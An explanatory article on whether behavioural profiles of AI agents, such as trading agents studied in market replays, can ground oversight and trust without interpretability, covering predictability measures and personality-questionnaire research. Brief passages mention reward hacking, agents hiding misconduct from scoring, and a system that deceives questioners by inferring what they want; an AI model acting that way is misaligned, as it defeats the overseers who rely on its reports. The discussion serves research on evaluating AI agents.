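# Behavioural profiles of AI agents and interpretability as grounds for oversight and trust

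## What is a behavioural profile, and how does it differ from interpretability?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as search, code or email. People who deploy agents or are affected by them would like to know in advance how a given agent will act. One aid is a behavioural profile, which summarises how an agent tends to act. Researchers build it from what the agent does or says, and intend it to hold across tasks. Another is interpretability, which is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers disagree about whether a good enough profile makes knowledge of the internals unnecessary for oversight and trust.

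### An agent that trades shares

Investment is a useful example because people already delegate it to agents. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that customers of the American brokerage Robinhood can choose between agents that run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Robinhood also lets customers link an outside agent to a separate account. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, such an agent can read the account's balances, positions and order history, and can buy and sell shares on its own. The customer is notified of every trade and is responsible for all of them.

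*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tests six models in replays of three periods in the US stock market: the 2020 crash and rebound, the 2022 decline and the 2026 rise. The agents are very simple, with no tools or long-term memory, so their parts are easy to see. After every fifth trading day, a program gathers the state of the market, the account's cash and holdings, and the prices and recent headlines of 56 large companies into one prompt. The model replies with a list of orders, which the program fills at the next morning's opening prices.

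The model is the neural network that turns the prompt into a reply. The harness is the software around the model, which decides what goes into the prompt, supplies the instructions and carries out the orders. The trajectory is the step-by-step record of one run. For an agent with tools, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, it usually contains the task instruction, the agent's comments, its tool calls and what the tools returned. This record can differ from what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked", which is true only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. For a trading agent, the broker's ledger shows whether a trade went through.

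An agent's behaviour depends heavily on its harness. In one of Wang's experiments, a single added rule told GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to keep 30% in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or bad. The share of its money in stocks dropped in all six pairs of runs, by 30.3 percentage points on average, although the model itself had not changed. A profile therefore has to state whether it describes the model alone or the model with its harness. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare the problem to a wine glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, but the glass and box together are a different object with a different fragility.

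### What a profile describes

Wang's runs provide enough data to sketch a behavioural profile. On an average day, the agents kept roughly half their money in stocks and the rest in cash. The five models that traded more than a few times favoured companies with good recent headlines and tended to sell the shares that had fallen furthest below their high for the year. In a companion experiment, three models could take positions worth up to twice their own money, but none of them borrowed. From these findings, a client could form a fair idea of what sort of investor was managing the account.

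The list mixes abilities, propensities and working styles, though. An *ability* is what an agent can do when a task demands it. The ability that matters most to an investor is picking shares that beat other shares, and Wang found no sign of it, since the agents' trades did no better than random shares from the same sector on the same day. A *propensity* is a tendency to act in a certain way under given conditions, such as leaving an offer of credit unused. *Working style* is how an agent gets through a task, for instance how much it plans or writes. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from users' reports that agents differ in initiative, caution, verbosity and willingness to push back, and uses *trait* for a tendency that recurs across tasks and distinguishes one agent from another.

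It is easy to mistake a propensity for an ability, such as a habit of holding cash for skill at picking stocks. In 2022 a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index lost 18.6%, and all six models lost less than that on average. The agents had only 44% of their money in stocks that year, so they had less to lose, and Wang found no stock-picking skill after accounting for this. The same habit left them behind the index in the rising market of 2026.

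The line between propensity and style is less clear. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ran 21 models in the same harness on live prices for 50 days. Llama4-Scout, a Meta model, always kept more than 20% in cash, while OpenAI's GPT-5 stayed below 10% except when risk was extreme. GPT-4o concentrated on a few technology companies, while GPT-5 spread its money widely. Yu and colleagues call these management styles, but a client who needs the money next month could reasonably call them propensities.

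### Why a test score is only evidence of a propensity

To call a glass fragile is to make a claim about what would happen if something struck it. The glass may sit on a shelf for a century and the claim can still be true. Voudouris and colleagues hold that abilities and propensities have this same form, which philosophers call a disposition. They write it as a conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ)

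Here v is the behaviour, π stands for the conditions, and θ stands for the properties of the system, which stay fixed while the conditions vary. For an ability, the conditions that matter are the demands of the task, such as the number of steps in a sum. For a propensity, they are incentives, such as how the user justifies a request, how urgent the need seems, and whether anyone appears to be watching. To measure either one, a researcher first chooses the system to test and identifies the conditions that might matter. The researcher then puts those conditions on a scale before seeing any results, varies them, and records how often the behaviour occurs, which gives a curve of frequency against conditions.

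Take the claim that a trading agent sells in a panic. The behaviour is selling most of the shares, and the conditions might include how far prices have fallen and whether the client has written in to say she is worried. Wang's runs through the 2020 crash supply two rough points on such a curve. At the market's peak on 19 February the agents had 69% of their money in stocks on average, and at its low on 23 March they had 14%. The average for the whole period was 49%, a figure that describes neither day and would be little use to someone worried about the next crash. (Even the two points fall short of a proper measurement, since prices, news and the agents' own holdings all changed together.)

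A clean record has the same weakness. If an agent has only ever traded in calm markets, the fact that it never sold in a panic is weak evidence about how it would behave in one. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, has the opposite problem. It samples a few contrived conditions, and a failure there doesn't show how close ordinary use comes to those conditions. Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the problem with single scores by imagining someone without a thermometer who dips eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, into a cup of tea. Five of the eight react, so the person reports the tea's temperature as 62.5%. That score rises with heat, but it also depends on which indicators happened to be in the kitchen.

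Their proposal is hard to carry out because, as they acknowledge, nobody has a mature theory of which conditions matter for AI systems. Their distinction between demands and incentives blurs in the trading case, because a crash makes the investor's problem harder and also makes selling more tempting. They accept that researchers may need other ways of dividing up the conditions. Some conditions are too dangerous to test, and for these they suggest extrapolating from safe ones, as engineers estimate a material's strength without pulling it apart. This requires agents to behave regularly enough for extrapolation to work, and whether they do is an empirical question.

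### What interpretability looks at instead

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations. These calculations use weights, which are numbers set during training, and produce intermediate numbers called activations for each input. Interpretability researchers read or alter the weights and activations to find out which internal steps produce a behaviour. These methods are called white-box. A behavioural profile needs only black-box methods, which use a model's inputs and outputs.

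A client might ask why the agent sold some shares after a bad headline. In a comparison with two models, Wang found that the agents sold 31.4% of the holdings that had bad news in the previous three days, against 20.3% of their other holdings. Anyone who read only those trajectories would conclude that the headlines were driving the sales. But when Wang ran the same agents with the headlines hidden, they still sold 31.2% of the holdings with bad news, so the cue had come from the prices. This is a strong example of behavioural evidence, because Wang found out which input mattered by changing one input and watching the output, without examining the model's internals.

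The experiment leaves open what the models did with the prices. They might have applied something like a rule for cutting losses, or they might have imitated what nervous investors do in the texts they trained on. Both would produce the same sales in these runs and could produce different ones elsewhere. An interpretability researcher with access to the weights would look for activations that track, say, the size of a loss, change them, and check whether the selling changes too. (This is a hypothetical study; Wang did nothing of the kind.)

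An agent's written reasons are outputs, so they are behavioural evidence, even when they seem to show what happens inside the model. In Wang's runs with headlines, the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, yet they earned about as much in runs without headlines. This doesn't prove the reasons false, but it does mean that someone has to test them, as with anything else an agent writes.

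The two kinds of evidence also differ in who can get them. A brokerage customer can see orders and messages, but only someone who has the model's weights can see its activations. Voudouris and colleagues argue that measuring dispositions does not depend on interpretability, since a researcher can find the difficulty at which a model starts to fail without knowing why. This seems right within the range of tested conditions, and the disagreement is mostly about conditions outside it.

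### Three senses of "predictable"

People may mean any of three things when they call an agent predictable, and an agent can be predictable in one of these senses but not the others.

*Repeatability* means that an agent gets the same result when it runs the same task again. Wang's agents were not very repeatable. Two runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets of tests. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores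 only 0.36. Scores were low across all the models, even though the team had turned off random word choice wherever a model allowed it.

*Consistency across tasks* means that the same tendency shows up in different kinds of work. Yu and colleagues also had their models trade on Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and saw similar management styles there. *AgentHabit* (2026) measured this kind of consistency by building a profile of each model from 10% of its 86 everyday tasks and looking for the nearest match among profiles from the remaining tasks. The nearest match was the same model 80% of the time and a model of the same family 99% of the time.

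An agent's tendencies can be steady even when its individual runs vary. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) compared profiles from separate batches of 25 trajectories, on a scale where zero means identical. Profiles of the same agent typically differed by 0.06 to 0.07, and profiles of different agents by 0.15 to 0.24. Averaging over 25 runs removes a lot of the noise that remains for a client with one account, who gets only one run.

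*Forecasting* means correctly stating in advance what an agent will do in conditions unlike any in which it has been observed. An overseer needs this most, but consistent behaviour does not guarantee it. Recognising a model by its habits, as in *AgentHabit*, is different from predicting what it will do in such conditions. In Yu and colleagues' study, the styles carried over from shares to Polymarket, but success did not. The correlation between the two markets in return per unit of risk was close to zero, and GPT-4.1 gained more than 6% on shares but lost more than 30% on Polymarket. Likewise, someone who had watched Wang's agents only up to the February 2020 peak would have had little reason to expect them to be almost out of the market five weeks later, unless the profile already covered how they respond to falling prices.

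Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for yet another property, how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. This is usually called calibration.

### Where the behavioural study of AI came from

The idea is older than today's agents. *Machine behaviour*, a 2019 review article in *Nature* by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, proposed a field that would study intelligent machines much as biologists study animals, by observation and experiment in the settings where the machines operate. It used "AI agents" for almost any algorithm that makes decisions, including those used in automated trading. One reason for the proposal was that companies guard their code and data, so outsiders can often see only inputs and outputs. Another was that even the source code may not be enough to predict what a system will do. Rahwan told Quanta Magazine (2019) that a hugely important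 side of machines "has nothing to do with how they're built".

The article was less one-sided than that remark. Rahwan and colleagues borrowed four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, who asked what a behaviour is for, what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual and how it evolved. They wanted answers to all four, and called for continued work on interpretability to help answer the question about mechanism.

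In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) extended the programme to agents that run on language models and drew the contrast more sharply. They describe "model-centric" research as trying to explain a model's internals, and behavioural research as trying to predict, evaluate and shape what agents do in context. They argue that behaviours such as negotiation and deception rarely come from the model alone, and appear once it has memory, tools and other parties to deal with. They compare the model to the brain, which makes action possible but does not determine it. Wang's cash rule fits this view well, because it changed an agent's conduct without changing the model. It is weaker as an argument against studying internals, because the rule had its effect only through the model's own computations. Zhang and colleagues present the behavioural approach as a necessary complement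 to model-centric work rather than a replacement for it.

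## Why might predictable behaviour be enough for trust?

Some writers go further than Zhang and colleagues and argue that knowing well how an agent behaves could be enough to trust it, meaning to rely on it without checking everything it does. The engineer Zena Assaad gives the plainest version of this argument in *What does it mean for AI to be ‘trustworthy’?*, writing that an AI system is like any other machine and that trust comes down to how reliably and safely people can use it for its intended purpose.

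People trust lifts because they behave predictably. But a lift does one thing, and an engineer knows how it works, whereas even the developers of a neural network struggle to say why it produced a given output. Still, a good record seems to be enough for trusting AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and a high fraction of those that scientists have compared with data are very accurate. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it fair to say that we are justified in believing its next prediction. However, the next protein is a lot like the last, while a trading agent may face a market unlike those it has traded in before, so its client needs more than a good record.

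### Disclosing an agent's "personality"

Hui Chia, a legal researcher at the University of Melbourne, proposed that developers should describe their agents' characters to the public. Chia's *In Machines We Trust* (2019), which the journal *Law, Technology and Humans* published on 23 September 2019, is about robo-advisers, programs that give financial advice without a human adviser. (Chia's later legal work includes *Autonomous AI* (2023), with Beck and colleagues, on autonomy and legal personhood, and doctoral research on who is responsible when medical AI causes harm.)

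Australian guidance expects firms to employ people who understand the rules behind their advice software. This expectation is hard to meet with a neural network, which has no rules that anyone can read. Experts can't just check its advice against conventional wisdom either, because part of its appeal is that it might find strategies nobody knows. Regulators could wait to see how the advice turns out, but this might take years, and clients could lose money in the meantime.

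Chia's alternative rests on three premises:

1. The public and regulators need a general understanding of how an agent will behave. They don't need an explanation of each decision.
2. Developers control that behaviour through reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards and avoid penalties.
3. Developers can translate the rewards and penalties into words that a layperson understands.

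Developers should therefore disclose three traits of an agent before release, and update the description whenever they change the system. The first is how far the agent prefers short-term gains to long-term ones (whether it is "greedy" or "prudent"). The second is how much risk of loss it will accept for a chance of gain. The third is whether its penalties cover breaking the law.

Chia illustrates the second premise with an agent that drives a race car. It gets 20 points for the fastest lap and 10 for finishing, and loses 2 for leaving the track and 10 for crashing. Suppose that a crash ends the race, and that a careful driver always finishes but never sets the fastest lap. Careful driving then earns 10 points. Driving flat out with a crash probability of q earns 30(1 − q) − 10q on average, which is more than 10 as long as q is below 50%. If the developer raises the reward for the fastest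 lap to 100, driving flat out earns more on average than careful driving as long as q is below 83%. A separate setting, the discount factor, controls greed by shrinking the value of a reward for every step of delay. A reward of 100 that is ten steps away counts as about 90 now with a factor of 0.99, but only about 35 with a factor of 0.9.

The example makes the mechanism clear, but it also shows a weakness of plain-language labels. Chia correctly calls the driver with the smaller prize the more conservative one, but on these numbers it would still accept almost an even chance of a crash. A client who read "conservative" on a label would probably expect a more cautious driver.

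The second premise fits today's language-model agents badly. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it with example answers, people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. PsyPost's *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* lists prompts, further training, preference data and standing instructions among the ways to shape a model's personality. None of these methods lets a developer set greed directly. If the training uses a discount factor, it applies to steps in a task and has no obvious connection with how a client's savings should grow over ten years. Someone other than the developer may also shape the model's behaviour after training. The cash rule in Wang's experiment was one sentence in a prompt, and a brokerage could add such a sentence without telling the company that trained the model.

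Even a simple reward only records what the developer asked for. Agents sometimes collect reward in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking, so an accurate description of the reward could still misdescribe the agent.

The proposal works better if developers measure the traits instead of inferring them from the training set-up. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) measured the risk appetite of several language models and found most of them risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff. Wang's agents look more cautious, since they held about half their money in cash. The studies used different set-ups, so they don't contradict each other, but "risk-neutral" would have been a poor guide to how Wang's agents managed their trading accounts.

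Chia also wants regulators to check independently whether an agent's performance matches its disclosed profile. This is probably the most durable part of the proposal, because the check works however the agent acquired its traits. It can be slow, though, since a regulator who wants to see how an agent handles a crash has to wait for one or simulate one. For the legal trait, Chia concedes that developers would struggle to turn financial law into penalties, because laws depend on context and interpretation, and asks them to disclose only whether they have done so and how far. That would help a regulator decide which agents to inspect first, but not predict what any of them will do.

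### How people trust one another

In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and Simon Myers point out that people are black boxes too, since nobody can inspect the roughly 100 trillion neural connections in their own brain or anyone else's. We still manage to predict one another and cooperate by asking for reasons, testing the answers and dealing with the same people repeatedly. Chater and Myers argue that if this is enough for trust between people, then people can trust AI systems on similar terms.

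They list five checks:

- changing an assumption and seeing how the answer changes;
- asking the system to justify what it said or did;
- comparing its answers to related questions;
- watching whether it stays coherent over a long exchange and not just in single replies;
- cross-examining it about apparent contradictions, such as a different answer yesterday.

One objection is that people have more than conversation to go on when they judge each other. They share a type of brain, an evolutionary history and a bodily life, so one person can assume that another's goals and experiences are roughly like their own. Chater and Myers accept this, and they also accept that a language model's account of its reasoning may have no reliable connection with the computation that produced its answer. They reply that human accounts are unreliable too. Psychologists have found that people often confabulate,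 which means they invent plausible reasons after the fact because they have no conscious access to what drove their choice. Trust between people survives this because we test each other's reasons rather than taking them at face value.

This reply shows that trust doesn't require honest and accurate self-explanation. But it doesn't replace the similarity between people, which gives us reason to expect that someone who has behaved sensibly in a hundred situations will do so in the next one. Much of the trust between strangers also depends on people having reputations, jobs and sometimes their liberty to lose.

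AI systems are easier to test than people in one respect, because a researcher can restart an agent from the same point as often as necessary and change one fact each time. Wang did this by hiding the headlines. Asking the agent "Would you have sold without that headline?" would only have produced another self-report. The check that changes an assumption is therefore much more informative when somebody actually makes the change than when the agent is asked to imagine it.

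Asking for reasons can even do harm. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people saw an AI's answers with different kinds of support. People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. In the revised version of the study, the differences across all four kinds of support just miss statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the gap may be partly due to chance. There is stronger evidence that explanations raised people's confidence without reliably raising their accuracy, and that explanations help when the reader can check them.

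Chater and Myers concede that a capable system might pass all five checks and still be unreliable in ways that matter, and that a coherent one might be trying to deceive. They want the probing to continue for as long as a system is in use, and they say that understanding the internals still matters a great deal for safety. Their claim is about "practical trust", the sort that lets someone get on with a day's work. More questions would catch a careless liar sooner, but would do less against a system that can work out which answers the questioner wants.

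### The intentional stance

Both arguments describe AI systems in terms that people normally reserve for each other, such as greed or reasons. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of this practice, first in a 1971 paper and most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can take the *physical stance* and work from its material make-up and the laws of physics. One can take the *design stance* and assume that it will work as its maker intended, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. Or one can take the *intentional stance* and treat it as a rational agent. This means working out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expecting it to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

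Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits, but a decent player who assumes that it wants to win and that it can see the threat to its queen will often get the move right. Dennett also held that a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires, and that having them requires nothing more. Critics reply that this makes it too easy to count as having beliefs. That dispute matters less here, because one can use the strategy on an agent without settling whether it believes anything.

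The intentional stance does not identify the mechanism inside a system. Someone who assumed that Wang's agents read bad news and feared losses would have predicted many of their sales correctly, although the sales didn't depend on the headlines. The mistake would have shown up only when news and prices pointed in different directions. The method also relies on the system being roughly rational. When a chess computer has a fault, attributing wants and beliefs to it no longer helps predict its moves. Dennett advises switching to the design or physical stance in such cases, which for a neural network means looking inside it.

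Successful prediction also does not amount to trust. A chess player predicts a computer's moves by assuming that it is trying to beat her. To trust an agent with her savings, she would also need grounds to think that its goals are compatible with hers. Predicting the agent by attributing goals to it gives her those grounds only if she has attributed the right goals.

### Knowing where an agent fails

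A third argument does not depend on beliefs and goals. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, argue that a system that often fails can still be safe to use if people know in advance where it will fail. They imagine six self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so their passengers can check the map or the weather and stay at home when a failure is likely. The failures of two others follow no simple pattern in roads or weather, so their passengers cannot use these checks to decide when to stay at home.

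What Zhou and colleagues want to predict is validity, V, which is any measurable outcome that people care about, such as success or safety. It depends on the task i, the system s and the user u. A predictor, written p̂, estimates the probability of each outcome before the system runs. They define the *unpredictability* of a system in use as the smallest average error that any available predictor can achieve:

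ℚ = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here F is the set of predictors that someone has the resources to build and run, E is the average over the cases that come up, v is the actual outcome, and S is a penalty that is lower for better forecasts. A common choice for S is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

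Two hypothetical agents each pay 1,000 invoices for a company. Agent A gets 90% right, and its errors could be on any invoice. Agent B gets only 80% right, but nearly all its errors are on the 200 invoices in foreign currency. The company has a clerk who can handle 200 of the invoices without making mistakes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices paid correctly | 900 | 800 |
| Errors on 800 home-currency invoices | 80 | 8 |
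| Errors on 200 foreign-currency invoices | 20 | 192 |
| Unpredictability ℚ (Brier score) | 0.090 | 0.016 |
| Errors left with the clerk's help | 80 | 8 |

The best forecast for A is a 90% chance of success every time. For B, it is 99% for home currency and 4% for foreign. With the clerk's help, B leaves a tenth as many errors as A, even though it is less accurate. Without the clerk, B makes twice as many errors as A, so predictability is useful only if somebody acts on the forecast. Predictability also can't be the only aim, since an agent that always fails is perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for what they call a *validity envelope*, the largest set of conditions in which the system performs well enough and the forecasts are accurate enough.

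Real envelopes separate successes from failures less cleanly. In one of their examples, a small separate model forecast whether versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would succeed at reformatting data. Refusing every task with a forecast chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. This filter is useful, but it raised the share of correct answers among the remaining tasks only from 55.2% to 69.2%, so about three in ten were still wrong.

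Someone may also be able to predict what a system will do but not whether the result will be good. Zhou and colleagues describe a program that sends every customer complaint to the same department. Its behaviour is simple, but to know which complaints it has sent to the right place, someone has to work out where each one belongs, which was the program's job. A behavioural profile can have the same limitation. It is easy to verify that an agent always keeps 20% in cash, but the client still has to work out whether 20% is wise this month.

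Their numerical examples mostly concern success at tasks, which in the terms used earlier is closer to ability than to propensity. The definition allows V to stand for honesty or obedience to instructions, but someone would have to score those outcomes reliably, and an agent that hides its misconduct makes the scores unreliable. Averaging can also hide how severe a rare failure is. If V records only success or failure, a failure that happens once in 10,000 invoices adds about 0.0001 to ℚ, whether it costs the company ten dollars or bankrupts it. The average also covers only the cases someone expects, so a low ℚ gives no assurance when the agent's work changes.

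Zhou and colleagues contrast their approach with interpretability, because a predictor needn't model how the system turns inputs into outputs. But their definition allows the set F to include predictors that read a model's activations, and they mention such tools as one way to forecast success. The wider dispute can therefore be tested by comparing how well these predictors and ones that see only behaviour forecast an agent's conduct. Behaviour is enough for this purpose unless reading activations improves the forecasts.

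## Do personality questionnaires measure a model's dispositions?

The easiest way to profile a model is to ask it to describe itself. Psychologists do this with people using inventories, which are lists of statements such as "I am the life of the party" that a person rates from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers now give models many kinds of inventories, including clinical ones. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), for example, uses the Beck Depression Inventory. The most popular inventories measure the Big Five traits, which are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative feelings). If the scores were sound, a developer could quickly meet a demand like Chia's for public disclosure of an agent's traits.

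### Why the early results looked good

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the most thorough case for the scores in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 models with two Big Five inventories, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 related questionnaires. Each prompt contained a short biography for the model to adopt ("My favorite food is mushroom ravioli"), one statement to rate, and the scale. They took the point on the scale that the model gave the highest probability as its answer, instead of having it write one. They combined 50 biographies with different wordings of the instructions and the scale to get 1,250 sets of answers from each model.

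The larger models trained to follow instructions did very well. Their answers to statements about the same trait agreed closely, and for the best two models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores on the long and short inventories had an average correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Their scores also correlated with scores on other questionnaires much as people's do; for example, higher agreeableness went with lower aggression. Models trained only to predict text mostly failed these checks.

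Serapio-García and colleagues then compared models' questionnaire scores with their writing. They told four models how strongly to express a trait, on a nine-level scale, and had them write social media posts. A separate program rated the personality in the posts, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the models' questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 for people.

However, the variation in all these results came from the prompts. A model told to be extremely extraverted will answer a questionnaire and write posts like an extravert, because the same instruction shapes both. This match is useful to a company that wants to set a chatbot's manner, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model acts without an assigned character or how one model differs from another. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits the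 claim to some models "under specific prompting configurations".

Serapio-García says in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, that rules for AI are pointless if regulators don't know what they are measuring. This is a fair standard, and it is hard to know what a questionnaire measures when a model answers it.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

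Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models without giving them a character to play. Ten were proprietary models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other 46 had weights that anyone can download. The team used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five were the Big Five scales of a 300-item inventory, which 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk through questionnaires or choices between gambles, and 1,507 people had also taken those.

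Part of a questionnaire score may come from response bias, which is a tendency to pick one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the question asks. Many inventories offer a way to estimate how much, because they mix two kinds of item. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is a *forward* item because agreeing with it raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is a *reversed* item because agreeing lowers it. An anxious person will agree with the forward item and disagree with the reversed one, while a respondent who simply favours high numbers will agree with both.

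Meyer and colleagues write a respondent's answer x to an item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the response bias and ε is random noise. The sign k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reversed ones, so the trait pushes the two kinds of answer in opposite directions while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Over many items the noise roughly averages out. The mean forward answer F is then θ + b, and the mean reversed answer R is 2m − θ + b. Subtracting one from the other isolates the trait, and adding them isolates the bias:

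trait estimate = m + (F − R)/2

bias estimate = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose that a model and a person both take a neuroticism test on a five-point scale, where the midpoint is 3.

| | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer to forward items | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean answer to reversed items | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Trait estimate | 3 + 0.2/2 = 3.1 | 3 + 1.8/2 = 3.9 |
| Bias estimate | 7.8/2 − 3 = 0.9 | 6.2/2 − 3 = 0.1 |

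A test with only forward items would score both the person and the model at 4.0, which is fairly anxious. That is about right for the person, but the model agreed that it worries and agreed almost as strongly that it stays calm, so its answers contain hardly any information about neuroticism. A test with only reversed items, flipped before scoring as usual, would put the person at 3.8 and the model at 2.2. The choice of items could therefore make the same model look anxious or calm.

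### How much of the difference between models is bias

If respondents in a group differ mainly in the trait, those who give high answers to forward items will give low answers to reversed ones, so the two will correlate negatively. The correlation will be positive if they differ mainly in bias. Meyer and colleagues found correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits among people, and between +0.61 and +0.81 among models.

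Under their response model, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation, where ρ is this correlation. For neuroticism, the models' correlation of 0.68 gives a share of 84%, and the human correlation of −0.82 gives 9%. Across all five traits, bias explains 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Leaving them out lowers the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, but bias still explains roughly 78–87% of the variation between models.

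These shares describe differences between models, so a low share doesn't show that the models lack the trait. If every model were equally calm, calmness would explain none of the differences between them. In fact, the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint. A respondent that ignored the content of the items would score there, but so would one with a middling personality, and the inventory can't distinguish the two.

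The bias also explains why many earlier scores seemed reliable. The usual measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, rises towards 1 as the items on a scale agree more closely. On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, agreement between items fell to about zero and alpha turned negative. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reversed items and the agreement between items was −0.95 for models, compared with −0.41 for people. Repeating a test wouldn't expose the bias, because it is fairly stable within an inventory.

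This seems to conflict with the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues found, since about half the items in their main inventory are reversed and bias alone can't produce consistent answers on such a test. The results probably differ because their biographies gave each model many characters to play. A model can answer coherently in character even if models without assigned characters differ mostly in bias.

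Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in choices between gambles. If the risky gamble is always labelled B, a model that tends to answer B will look like a risk-taker. The bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality inventory. Anyone choosing a trading agent by its measured appetite for risk should check whether the testers varied the position of the risky option.

More capable models have less of this bias, but they still have some. Among the downloadable models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the weights in the network), size made only a small difference that could be due to chance. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about double the typical person's on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and Meyer and colleagues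 tested them in April and May 2026, so newer ones may be less biased. The cause is unclear. Some models lean towards the low end of the scale, whereas training that makes models eager to agree would push them all towards the high end.

### Comparing what models report with what they do

Even without this bias, a questionnaire would be useful for oversight only if its scores also predicted conduct. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with conduct in 12 models. The models completed a Big Five inventory and a self-control questionnaire, then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them. In another, it answers a moral dilemma and then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, which tests whether it changes its answer to agree.

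Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Alibaba's largest Qwen model matched the human pattern 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above chance. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but their tendency to give way to the user changed little or inconsistently.

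One objection is that this test was too hard, because broad traits predict particular acts poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Several of the same researchers addressed this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) by replacing the broad statements with ones about the specific task, such as an intention to flip cards carefully in this game. In people, such stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The team ran each of 11 models about 54 times per task with varied settings, and checked whether changes in a model's self-reports correlated with changes in its behaviour.

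| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving way to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Big Five scores did not predict behaviour in either setting. The specific questions predicted it about as well as they do in people when the model could still see its earlier answers. When the task came in a new conversation, the link stayed strong only for honesty, and only two of the 11 models still showed a clear overall link between what they reported and what they did. The column for separate conversations matters more for oversight, because a deployed agent will not usually have its pre-release answers in its context. On a fourth task, which measured stereotyping, the link was stable but negative, with models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes showing more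 of them.

Specific wording also seems to matter for changing an agent's behaviour. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents played a foraging game with predators. Their risk-taking rose steadily across five levels of instructions that spelled out what an agent intends to do when it faces a risk. Han and colleagues' results therefore don't show that assigned characters never affect behaviour. Instructions that work give people a way to control an agent, but they don't make the agent's description of itself more accurate.

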